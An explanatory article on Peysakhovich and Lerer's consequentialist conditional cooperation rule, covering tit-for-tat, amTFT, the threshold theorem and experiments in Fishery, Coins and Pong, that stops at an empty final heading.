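# Consequentialist conditional cooperation: Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents that judge a partner by their own rewards

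## The problem of cooperating with a partner whose actions are hidden

Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) is a rule for an artificial agent that plays a game with a partner whose actions it cannot fully see. The agent keeps a running account of its own rewards, cooperating while the account stays above a threshold and playing selfishly when it falls below. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer of Facebook AI Research proposed the rule in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. They posted the paper online on 19 October 2017 and presented it as a poster at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

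The rule is meant for social dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff but each party gains by cheating a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted an agent that cooperates with cooperators, does not let a defector exploit it, and makes cooperation the profitable choice for partners who might do either. Researchers already knew how to build something close to this for games in which each player can see the other's actions. It was still unclear what an agent should do when it cannot see its partner's actions or cannot work out where they will lead. "Consequentialist" here means only that the agent judges its partner by results and ignores the actions and intentions behind them.

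### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

The simplest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. With the conventional payoffs it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns defecting is also worse than cooperating, since it averages only 2.5 each.

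Repeating the game changes the incentives, because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A partner that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, a total of 5 over two rounds, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. A partner that keeps defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Over a long enough game, a partner that knows it faces tit-for-tat does best to cooperate.

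Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, fourteen programs by invited experts, plus one that moved at random, played 200-round matches against each other and against themselves. Tit-for-tat scored the most points, and it won again in a second tournament of 63 programs whose designers knew the first one's results. Axelrod said it succeeded because it was "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear".

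Tit-for-tat's victories are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the first tournament's scores to work out who would have won if the programs had been split into three groups of five, with a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and a rival program won 30%. But the eight programs that never defected first took 99.7% of the wins, so niceness held up much better than tit-for-tat itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted the strategy's properties, and their list is close to Axelrod's: tit-for-tat is easy to explain, begins by cooperating, rewards a cooperative partner, avoids exploitation and forgives.

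### When cooperation is more than a single move

Copying a partner's last move requires knowing whether that move was cooperation or defection. This is clear in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the rules label the two actions, but most dilemmas have no such labels. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of individual actions. A policy is a rule that maps what a player observes to the probabilities of its actions. In one of their games, two players gather apples on a grid, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play after two hits. A step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection, and even a single shot is weak evidence of either. To classify policies as cooperative or defecting, Leibo and colleagues had to measure how often each policy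 fired the beam and choose a threshold.

Games of this sort are Markov games, which move from state to state depending on what both players do. In a partially observed Markov game, each player sees only part of what happens. Harm may also come long after the act that caused it. For these reasons, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, judged tit-for-tat "clearly not applicable to realistic situations". To reciprocate, an agent has to learn what cooperation consists of before it can decide when to cooperate.

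### Why selfish training ends in defection

The usual tool for such learning is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. For games, researchers often combine it with self-play, where copies of the agent play against each other and each treats the other as part of its environment. This works very well in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that self-play is not guaranteed to produce a good outcome in other games.

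In a social dilemma, both copies usually learn to defect, which leaves them worse off than if they had both cooperated. Early in training, neither has a consistent response to the other's moves. Defection brings a higher reward in every round against a partner whose next move does not depend on yours, so both copies drift towards it. Once both always defect, neither gains by changing alone.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested this on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, which first appeared before the CCC paper. They made the conditions easy for the learners, which could remember the previous round and started as if both had just cooperated. Each game had only a 5% chance of ending after any round. The learners could have found tit-for-tat or other rules that sustain cooperation, but they didn't find any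 of them reliably. They cooperated robustly only when the payoff for cheating was so low that cooperating was the better move anyway, and the game was no longer a dilemma. Human subjects do learn to cooperate in repeated games with comparable settings.

The same result appears with large language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary self-play training led models from several families to play greedily in every game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models at first earned more than greedy play would, but lost that advantage as training went on. In a bargaining game, they told each other honestly what they held, then proposed to take all the coins.

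### Two policies instead of one

Lerer and Peysakhovich's way round this was to stop asking a single training run to discover conditional cooperation. They trained two policies separately, before play, and wrote the rule for switching between them by hand. Both come from self-play, and only the reward differs:

- For the selfish policy, each player receives its own reward.
- For the cooperative policy, each player receives the sum of both players' rewards.

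In the second schedule, both players maximize the same reward, so training is equivalent to training a single agent that controls both of them, and the standard convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. The first schedule, selfish self-play, has no such general guarantee. If it does converge, it converges (up to approximation error) to an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

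Peysakhovich and Lerer's main test bed was a game called Coins, in which two players move around a 5×5 board where coins of two colors appear. Picking up any coin earns a point, but picking up a coin of the partner's color takes two points from the partner. Players trained to be selfish collected coins of both colors, while players trained to cooperate collected only their own. Two cooperative players averaged 68 points each, and two selfish players averaged 2. When a selfish player met a cooperative one, the selfish player scored 109 and the cooperative player lost 56. These four payoffs fall in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that each "move" is now a policy that runs for hundreds of steps.

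Training an agent to care about its partner's rewards is therefore not enough. In a Stag Hunt, where hunting together is best for everyone but hunting alone is dangerous, one such agent can help lead a selfish learner to the good outcome, because neither player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. In Coins, a selfish partner can easily exploit the same agent, so the agent needs a way to tell when to stop cooperating.

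### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching rule is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The agent starts with the cooperative policy and does the following at every step.

1. It compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If they match, there is nothing to charge.
2. If they differ, it estimates what the partner stands to gain. It simulates many copies of the game from the current position. Half begin with the action the partner really took and half with the cooperative one, and in all of them both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average total reward is the debit for that step.
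3. It adds the debit to a running total. As long as the total stays below a fixed limit, it goes on cooperating.
4. When the total passes the limit, it works out, again by simulation, a number of turns *k* such that *k* turns of selfish play would cost the partner more than the cheating brought in. It then plays the selfish policy for *k* turns.
5. It sets the total back to zero and returns to cooperation.

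In symbols, the debit is

$$D = Q_2(s, a_2) - Q_2(s, a_2^C),$$

where $Q_2(s,a)$ is the total reward the partner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and both sides cooperate afterwards, $a_2$ is what the partner did, and $a_2^C$ is what the cooperative policy would have done. The debit measures the partner's gain and takes no account of the agent's own loss. A partner that steals a coin in Coins runs up a debit of roughly one point, although the theft costs the victim two.

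Judging an action by its value rather than by whether it matches the expected action matters a great deal in practice, because two cooperative policies from separate training runs will often walk to the same coin by different routes. In the simulations the routes have equal value, so the debit averages zero and cooperation continues. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a grim rule that switches permanently to selfish play the first time the partner takes an action the agent's own cooperative policy would not have taken. Two grim agents averaged 2 points each in Coins, the same as two defectors, whereas two amTFT agents averaged 63.

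Unlike tit-for-tat, which waits for the partner to cooperate before cooperating again, an amTFT agent returns to cooperation when its punishment phase ends, whatever the partner did in the meantime. A committed defector can exploit every return. Against one, the amTFT agent averaged −14 points, compared with the 2 it would have averaged by defecting throughout. The defector also did worse than a cooperator in its place, earning 32 points instead of 65.

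Those figures come from matches between finished policies, so they don't show whether a partner that is still learning could find a way to cheat. To test this, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy, calling that player the teacher, and trained a selfish learner against it from scratch in Coins. The learner came to exploit a purely cooperative teacher. With a selfish teacher it also learned to grab coins, but more slowly, because the teacher reached most of them first. With an amTFT teacher, which switched between a cooperative and a selfish policy, the learner came to cooperate, and both players ended with higher payoffs.

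Peysakhovich and Lerer tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, but it failed. They attribute the failure to the learning algorithm. A threat of later punishment works only on a learner that gives distant rewards nearly the same weight as immediate ones, and their algorithm was unstable at that setting. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the teaching result still comes from one small game.

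### What remains when the actions are out of sight

To use this method, the agent must see each of the partner's actions, or it has nothing to compare in the first step. It must also know how the partner is rewarded, and know the state of the game well enough to start simulations from it. Its forecasts have to be accurate, since small errors add up in the running total.

A learned estimate of $Q_2$ can replace the simulations and save computing time, but it has to be accurate in exactly the situations that cooperators never reach. In Coins, cooperative players never take each other's coins, so their games don't show what a theft is worth. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a second round of training, with selfish and random moves mixed in, before the estimate was usable, and the simulations still worked better.

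In one of the games in the CCC paper, two players fish from opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see the other side. An amTFT agent cannot compute even its first debit in this game because it cannot see its partner's actions. It can still see its own catch, but a poor catch may mean either a greedy partner or bad luck.

Economists had worked on this problem since the 1980s. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel that has to enforce its own agreement while demand fluctuates. Its firms can see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, so a low price may mean that a member has broken the agreement or only that demand was weak. Whatever the cause, the firms respond to a low price by no longer restricting their output for a time.

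An even closer relative is the "review strategy" of Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*. For example, an employer can see whether each job succeeds, which depends partly on chance, but not how hard the worker tries. From time to time the employer adds up the results since the last review. If they are good enough, a new review period begins. If not, both sides act for a while as they would in a one-off deal, and then start afresh. Radner likened this to a quality-control chart. He also recognized that because reliable evidence takes time to accumulate, the threat deters less the more the worker discounts the future.

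Peysakhovich and Lerer cite Green and Porter but not Radner. Still, Radner's employer clearly resembles a CCC agent, since both use cumulative results to judge conduct they cannot see. One difference is that the employer starts a new tally after each review, while a CCC agent keeps a single tally for the whole game. A larger difference is what they know beforehand. The employer plays the same short game repeatedly and knows what good work looks like and how often it should succeed. A CCC agent plays one long game once, and must learn through training both how to cooperate and how much reward cooperation should bring.

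## The reward threshold and what its theorem guarantees

A CCC agent judges its partner only by its own average reward so far. This average is useful only if it settles over time and settles at a lower level when the partner cheats. Most of Peysakhovich and Lerer's assumptions are meant to ensure these two conditions.

### The game and its long-run averages

The setting is a two-player partially observed Markov game with a finite set of states $S$ and a set of actions for each player, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Both players act at the same time in each round. The current state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state and of each player's observation and reward. Rewards are bounded. In the fishing game, the state includes the positions of both players and all the fish.

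A policy $\pi_i$ depends only on player $i$'s latest observation, so the running average is a CCC agent's only record of its partner's past behavior.

A player's payoff from a pair of policies is its average reward per round in the long run,

$$V_i(s, \pi_1, \pi_2) = \lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} r^i_k\right],$$

where $s$ is the starting state and $r^i_k$ is player $i$'s reward in round $k$. Every round counts equally, however late it comes, so nothing that happens in a finite stretch of play changes the payoff. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the best policy is the same when the discounting is slight enough, so the standard algorithms still work.

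Reward ergodicity is the assumption that, for any fixed pair of policies, player $i$'s average reward converges with probability 1 to a rate $\rho^i_{\pi_1\pi_2}$ that doesn't depend on the starting state. This holds if each pair of policies eventually leads play into a single set of states and keeps it moving among them forever. It can fail if a mistake can do permanent damage. For example, if overfishing could wipe out the fish for good, two cooperative players would earn one rate on a healthy lake and another on an empty one. The agent then couldn't tell from a low average how its partner was behaving now.

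### The threshold and the remaining assumptions

Write $\rho_{CC}$ for the agent's reward rate when both players follow their cooperative policies, $\rho_{CD}$ for its rate when it cooperates and the partner plays selfishly, and $\rho_{DD}$ for its rate when both play selfishly. The threshold is

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The agent follows its cooperative policy $\pi^C$ while its average reward is above $T$, and its selfish policy $\pi^D$ otherwise. The slack $\alpha$ sets how lenient the agent is. With $\alpha$ near 0, it cooperates only while it earns nearly the full reward of cooperation, and with $\alpha$ near 1, it keeps cooperating through almost anything a selfish partner does.

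Several pairs of cooperative policies may maximize the total payoff, and agents trained separately may well learn different ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that these pairs are interchangeable, meaning that two agents still maximize the total if each takes its policy from a different pair.

Games where this fails are easy to find. Suppose two players each choose B or S, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both matching pairs maximize the total, but if one player has learned B and the other has learned S, both get 0. A CCC agent would then respond as it does to a defector.

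Even interchangeable policies may divide the total reward differently. In the amTFT paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich also assumed that every cooperative pair divides it in the same way. The CCC paper doesn't state this assumption, but its rule depends on it. An agent that expects 3 per round from cooperation sets its threshold a little below 3. If its partner has learned an equally efficient policy that gives the agent only 2, the agent will punish the partner even though the partner is fully cooperating.

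Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that many real situations offer several such ways to cooperate, with each party preferring a different one. In one of their examples, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1 if both choose B, each gets 2 if both choose S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Maximizing the total reward favors B, while maximizing the worse-off player's reward favors S. If two builders train their agents to different standards, each agent can be cooperating by its own standard and still get nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer treat this coordination problem as beyond the scope of their paper.

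The selfish policies must form an equilibrium, and both players must earn less from them than from mutual cooperation. Against a cooperator, an agent that plays selfishly some of the time must also earn at least as much as one that always cooperates. The Prisoner's Dilemma clearly meets this last condition, since each selfish round against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. It is less obvious that a game played on a board does, because if cooperation is rewarded at one end and selfish play at the other, a player that keeps switching policies may spend its time walking between the two and earn less than it would by sticking to either policy.

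In an appendix, Peysakhovich and Lerer weaken the mixing condition by giving the agent two thresholds, which slows its switching between policies. Suppose the agent turns selfish when its average reward drops below the lower threshold and cooperates again only when the average rises above the higher one. Late in a long game the average moves slowly, so the agent keeps each policy for a long stretch and the reward lost in switching becomes negligible. It is then enough that steady selfish play against a cooperator yields at least as much reward as steady cooperation.

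### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 has two parts, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "Cooperation Wins" and "Defecting Doesn't Pay". In both, player 1 is a CCC agent.

1. Cooperation Wins: if the partner always follows its cooperative policy, both players' average rewards converge to their rates under mutual cooperation.
2. Defecting Doesn't Pay: if the partner's policy leaves the agent with less than $T$ in the long run, the partner's own long-run average is at most what it would get from mutual selfish play, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

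Cooperation Wins needs a proof because bad luck can push the agent's average reward below $T$ even when the partner cooperates, especially early on, and the agent then plays selfishly. The proof shows that, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, this happens only finitely many times.

The argument starts from $T$ being lower than $\rho_{CC}$. By the mixing condition, a partner that turns selfish against a cooperator earns no less than before. The total reward falls, so the agent must earn less. Therefore $\rho_{CD}$ is below $\rho_{CC}$, and $T$ lies between them.

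The agent's surplus is $R_t - tT$, where $R_t$ is its total reward after $t$ rounds. The surplus is positive exactly when the agent's average reward is above the threshold $T$. Against a steady cooperator, the agent earns at a rate of at least $\rho_{CC}$, however it mixes its two policies. This step requires the mixing condition because reward ergodicity covers only fixed policies, and a CCC agent switches policies based on its past rewards. After some point, therefore, the average very probably stays above the midpoint between $T$ and $\rho_{CC}$. The surplus is then at least $t(\rho_{CC}-T)/2$, which grows without bound.

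A large enough surplus makes cooperation permanent. Suppose both players cooperate from now on. By reward ergodicity there is some number of rounds $t_0$ after which their average, counted from now, very probably stays above $T$. Only the first $t_0$ rounds are dangerous, and the agent can lose only so much in them because rewards have a lower limit. If no reward is larger than $r_{max}$ in size, the surplus shrinks by at most $t_0(r_{max} + T)$. An agent with more than that in hand will very probably never fall below the threshold again. (Peysakhovich and Lerer require a surplus of only $t_0 r_{max}$, which leaves out the rise in the required total during those rounds. The slip is harmless, because the surplus eventually passes the larger figure too.)

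So the agent plays selfishly in only finitely many rounds, which don't affect the long-run average. Because the policies are interchangeable, the cooperation that follows earns the full total even if the two players learned their policies separately.

The proof of Defecting Doesn't Pay is much shorter. If the agent's average reward converges to a value below $T$, then from some round on it stays below $T$ and the agent always plays $\pi^D$. The partner then faces a fixed selfish policy, and because the selfish policies form an equilibrium, it can do no better than its rate under mutual selfish play.

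### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, $\rho_{CC}$ is 3 and $\rho_{CD}$ is 0. A slack of 0.05, the value in Peysakhovich and Lerer's illustration of the fishing game, gives

$$T = 0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 0 = 2.85.$$

The agent has no average before its first reward, so we assume it starts by cooperating. The figures in the rest of this section are derived from the definitions, not from experiments.

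Suppose the two players cooperate for 1,000 rounds and the partner then starts to defect. The agent gets nothing in each round of defection, but its average reward falls slowly because it still includes the high rewards from the earlier rounds.

| After | Rounds played | Agent's total | Agent's average | Agent's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.000 | Cooperate |
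| 52 defections by the partner | 1,052 | 3,000 | 2.852 | Cooperate |
| 53 defections by the partner | 1,053 | 3,000 | 2.849 | Defect |
| 1 round in which only the partner cooperates | 1,054 | 3,005 | 2.851 | Cooperate |

The partner defects 53 times without punishment and earns 265 points from those rounds, compared with the 159 it would have earned by cooperating. This allowance grows with the length of the good record, and would be 527 defections after 10,000 rounds of cooperation. Radner noticed a similar weakness in his review strategies, where a worker with a very good record could "coast" to the end of the review period, but a CCC agent keeps a single tally that has no such end.

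The last row of the table shows how a partner can restore cooperation. The partner cooperates while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5 points and raises its average back above the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". One round is enough here because the agent's average had only just fallen below 2.85.

The longer the partner waits to apologize, the more rounds it must cooperate alone. If it defects for ten more rounds, both players get 1 point in each, and the agent has 3,010 points after 1,063 rounds, nearly 20 below the threshold. Each round of one-sided cooperation closes the gap by only 2.15, the difference between 5 and 2.85, so the partner must now cooperate alone for ten rounds. This loses it 10 points compared with continued mutual defection, which it recovers in five rounds of restored cooperation. Apologizing is therefore worthwhile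 for a patient partner, provided it knows how the agent decides.

### Cheating within the slack

The "Defecting Doesn't Pay" guarantee applies only to a partner that pushes the agent's long-run reward below $T$, so it doesn't cover one that cheats too little to do that.

If the partner repeatedly cooperates for 20 rounds and then defects once, the agent earns 60 points in every 21 rounds, an average of 2.857. Its running average never drops to 2.85, so it cooperates throughout. The partner averages 3.095, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. As the share of defections approaches 5%, the partner's average approaches 3.10. No other pattern does better, because 3.10 is the most that any mix of the game's four outcomes can give the partner while leaving the agent with 2.85.

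The theorem shows that full cooperation beats a policy that drives the agent below its threshold, but not that full cooperation is the partner's best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it isn't. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved the stronger result for an idealized amTFT with exact values and no noise. If mutual cooperation is worth sufficiently more to the partner than mutual selfish play, then even a partner that knows everything does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent is cooperating. The guarantees differ because the two agents see different things. An ideal amTFT agent reacts to any profitable deviation as soon as it happens, but a CCC agent has to tolerate some low rewards because they may be due to bad luck.

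In this game the partner can gain at most $2\alpha$ per round from the loophole, and the agent can lose at most $3\alpha$. A smaller slack $\alpha$ would shrink both amounts, but in a game with random rewards it would also make the agent punish more cooperators who had merely been unlucky.

A large $\alpha$ is much more dangerous, although the theorem allows any value below 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.3, which is less than the 1 per round that the agent gets from mutual defection. Against a partner that always defects, the agent defects until its average rises above 0.3, then cooperates until it falls below 0.3, and so on. Its average settles at 0.3, which means it cooperates in about 70% of rounds. The permanent defector earns 3.8 per round, more than a cooperator would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the agent's long-run reward is not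 below $T$. But to hold a permanent defector to the payoff of mutual defection, the rule needs a $T$ above $\rho_{DD}$, which in this game means an $\alpha$ below two thirds.

The same caution applies to another claim by Peysakhovich and Lerer, that a CCC agent will get at least $\rho_{DD}$ in the long run against a partner that learns its best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is true with a slack of 0.05, where the best reply leaves the agent with about 2.85, well above $\rho_{DD}$, but it is false with a slack of 0.9.

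### When two CCC agents fall out

Cooperation Wins applies to a partner that cooperates no matter what, so it doesn't cover another CCC agent, which also stops cooperating when its own rewards are poor.

If both agents' average rewards are below 2.85 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect and get 1 each. Their averages fall further, so they keep defecting forever. Each needs a run of good rewards before it will cooperate, and only the other can provide it. Either could end the deadlock by cooperating, but under the rule an agent below its threshold plays selfishly. Defecting Doesn't Pay applies to this pair, but it establishes only that neither gets more than 1.

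A single early mistake is enough to cause this. Suppose two CCC agents are cooperating and one defects once by accident.

- In rounds 1 to 5, the accident leads to permanent mutual defection. The victim retaliates once, after which both averages are below 2.85.
- In rounds 6 to 20, the victim also retaliates once, but the two agents have now built up enough reward for both averages to end above 2.85. Cooperation resumes.
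- From round 21 on, the victim's average stays above the threshold and it does not react at all.

The rule is therefore forgiving late in a game, but cooperation breaks down easily at the start. It is closer to tit-for-tat than to amTFT, since restoring cooperation requires one player to cooperate while being punished. A lucky streak of random rewards might get a deadlocked pair cooperating again, but this becomes less likely as the game goes on and each player's average reward settles towards the rate of mutual selfish play.

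### Short games and hostile partners

Peysakhovich and Lerer state that the theorem gives only long-run guarantees. How long the agent takes to detect exploitation depends on how random the rewards are and how quickly the starting state stops affecting the game. If rewards are very noisy or the game changes slowly, the agent needs a long game to have a fair chance of detecting exploitation. A known ending is a problem even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rewards have no noise. In a game of exactly 1,053 rounds, a partner can cooperate 1,000 times and defect in the last 53. It finishes with 3,265 points instead of the 3,159 it would get by always cooperating, and the game ends before the agent can respond.

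The paper offers no general guarantee against a partner that wants to destroy value, however long the game lasts. The equilibrium behind $\pi^D$ limits how much a partner can gain, but not how much harm it can do. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma had a third action that gave both players −10 points whenever either chose it. No partner interested in its own reward would choose it, so the selfish policies would still form an equilibrium. A partner that chose it in every round would hold the agent at −10 per round, and the agent could do nothing about it except keep defecting.

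Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest a way to extend the rule to some games that are not reward-ergodic. Suppose an unknown and lasting condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor, as when both fish in a poor lake. An agent that judged its partner by its own catch would mistake the effect of the lake for defection. It could instead treat a growing gap between the two players' rewards as the sign of defection, but it would then need to observe its partner's rewards.

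## Building the agent and testing it in Fishery, Coins and Pong

The theorem's threshold is a long-run rate of reward, but real games have a limited length. A match of Fishery, the lake game Peysakhovich and Lerer built for the paper, lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that waits for its average reward to settle may detect a defector too late. The agent needs to know how much total reward a cooperator would normally have by step 50 or step 500, and how far below that total bad luck alone could leave it.

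### Estimating the threshold by simulation

The agent gets both numbers by simulating games with the policies it learned in training. In the tournaments it ran two batches alongside the real match. In 32 simulated games both sides cooperated, and in another 32 the agent cooperated while its partner played selfishly. Every simulated game moved forward one step whenever the real one did. After $t$ steps the threshold is

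$$\hat{T}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{R}^{CC}_t + \alpha\,\bar{R}^{CD}_t,$$

where $\bar{R}^{CC}_t$ is a low percentile, $q$, of the agent's total reward in the cooperative games and $\bar{R}^{CD}_t$ is its mean total in the games against a selfish partner. The agent cooperates while its real total is above $\hat{T}_t$. With $q$ set at 0.1, $\bar{R}^{CC}_t$ is about the fourth-lowest of the 32 cooperative totals.

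Both parameters control how lenient the agent is. The percentile $q$ accounts for luck, because the fourth-lowest total is close to the average when rewards are steady and much lower when they are erratic. The slack $\alpha$ lowers the threshold by a fixed share of the reward the agent would lose to a defector, however noisy the game is. Raising $q$ or lowering $\alpha$ makes the agent miss fewer defectors but punish more unlucky cooperators.

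Besides luck, the starting position can lower a cooperator's total in a short game. The threshold allows for this because the simulated games also start from the beginning. If the first good catch usually takes a while, the threshold stays low at first. A partner from another training run may also cooperate in a slightly different way, which can lower the total too. The simulations don't capture this difference because the agent uses its own policies for both sides, so the margin has to be wide enough to cover it.

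An amTFT agent must know the current state of the real game, but a CCC agent needs only typical totals for a game of this kind. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a CCC agent could calculate these totals once, for the longest game of interest, and reuse them in every later match.

### The divided lake

The lake in Fishery is split into two 5×5 grids, and each player stays on its own side. Fish appear at random, start young and mature as they swim towards the opposite side. A player catches a fish by walking over it, and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. So a player can take 1 point for a young fish now or let it swim across, where it will be worth 3 to the partner. Cooperators let young fish go, while defectors catch both kinds.

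Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents on each reward schedule, selfish and cooperative, for 40,000 games. They then drew policies at random from the pool, so that agents met opponents they had never trained with. In the example they show, with $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, cooperators' totals stay mostly above the threshold when their partners cooperate, but are mostly below it after a short time when their partners defect.

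Peysakhovich and Lerer summarized the tournament with three scores from their work on amTFT. SelfMatch is the payoff a strategy gets against another player using the same strategy. Safety is the strategy's payoff against a defector minus what a defector gets against another defector, so a score near zero means the strategy is hard to exploit. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy than by defecting against it.

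| Strategy in Fishery | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Always defect | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

The underlying payoffs follow from these scores. Two cooperators get 141 each and two defectors get 64 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 36 less than 64, or about 28, and the defector gets 31 more than 141, or about 172. (Calculated from the defectors' IncentC score, the cooperator's payoff is 30, so the figures agree to within a couple of points.) Fishery is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma between policies. A player who defects against a cooperator instead of cooperating gains 31 points, while its partner loses 113.

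Against a defector, a CCC agent gets about 61 points, 3 fewer than if it had defected from the start. Its partner gets 64 more points by cooperating than by defecting, so if a cooperator gets close to the full 141, a defector gets about 77. The defector gets slightly more than it would under mutual defection because the agent takes time to react, but less than half of what it would get against an unconditional cooperator.

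Two CCC agents get 125 each, which recovers 61 of the 77 points between mutual defection and full cooperation, or about 79%. The remaining fifth is probably lost to false alarms. By construction, about one cooperative game in ten is below $\bar{R}^{CC}_t$ at any given step, and the slack sets the threshold only slightly below that, by 5 or 6 points at the end of the game if $\alpha$ is 0.05. When one agent has a poor run and starts to eat young fish, fewer mature fish reach its partner, whose total then drops towards the threshold. The long-run theorem doesn't rule out this breakdown in cooperation between two CCC agents, though it evidently didn't ruin most of the play in Fishery.

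These are good results, but the partners were easy to classify. Each followed a fully cooperative policy, a fully selfish one or the CCC rule itself. A partner that ate just a few young fish, and so stayed within the slack, would have been a harder test. The partners had also all learned by the same procedure, which makes it more likely that their ways of cooperating fit together.

### Why one kind of training failed

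Peysakhovich and Lerer found that actor-critic methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, could not learn to cooperate in Fishery. These methods learn a policy along with an estimate, called the critic, of how much reward to expect from each situation. They use this estimate to evaluate each action soon after the agent takes it, without waiting for the game to end.

They suspect the cause was that the agents had no memory and saw only their own half of the lake. Suppose a young fish is about to leave that half. If the agent eats it, the agent gets 1 point. If the agent lets it go, the partner may get 3 points some time later. The fish disappears from view in both cases, so the two situations look identical to the agent and the critic has to give them the same value. Eating the fish then looks better by 1 point, although letting it go is better for a pair that shares its rewards.

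A cooperator should leave young fish and catch mature ones, whatever is in the hidden half of the lake. The agents therefore did not need memory, as long as training did not depend on estimating values. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than the average for a batch of games. That reward includes even a fish that the partner catches twenty steps later. The agents learned to cooperate when trained this way.

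### Coins and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer also returned to Coins, on a larger 8×8 board with ten trained copies of each type of agent. CCC again cooperated with cooperators and with itself, and avoided exploitation. Both players can see everything in this game, but CCC did about as well as amTFT without using the partner's moves.

The more informative comparison is in the Pong Player's Dilemma, the version of Pong in which the scorer gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Each goal lowers the pair's combined score by a point, so the pair does best when nobody scores. Peysakhovich and Lerer reused the 18 pairs of agents that had learned from pixels in the amTFT work. The selfish agents tried to win every rally, while the cooperative agents hit the ball gently back and forth.

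Peysakhovich and Lerer then made a risky version of Pong. The scorer still gains 1 point, but the opponent now loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is still 2 points, so they kept the policies from the ordinary game. Matches in the risky version lasted 1,000 steps.

| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Risky Pong: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
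|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC scores slightly better than amTFT on all three measures, but its lead on Safety and IncentC is too small to mean much. Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier reported amTFT scores of −2, −1 and 2.5 for the same game, although the payoffs in that paper imply a Safety score of −4, not −1. The comparison does show that CCC roughly matches amTFT with much less computation, since CCC doesn't have to estimate the value of the partner's moves.

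Ordinary Pong suits CCC well. Cooperators almost never score against each other, so a cooperator's total stays at zero and any loss of points is strong evidence of defection. With a slack of 0.05, the threshold would be only about 1 point below zero at the end of the game and closer to zero before that. The agent loses 2 points when its partner scores, so a single goal is enough to make it selfish.

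### Why CCC fails in risky Pong

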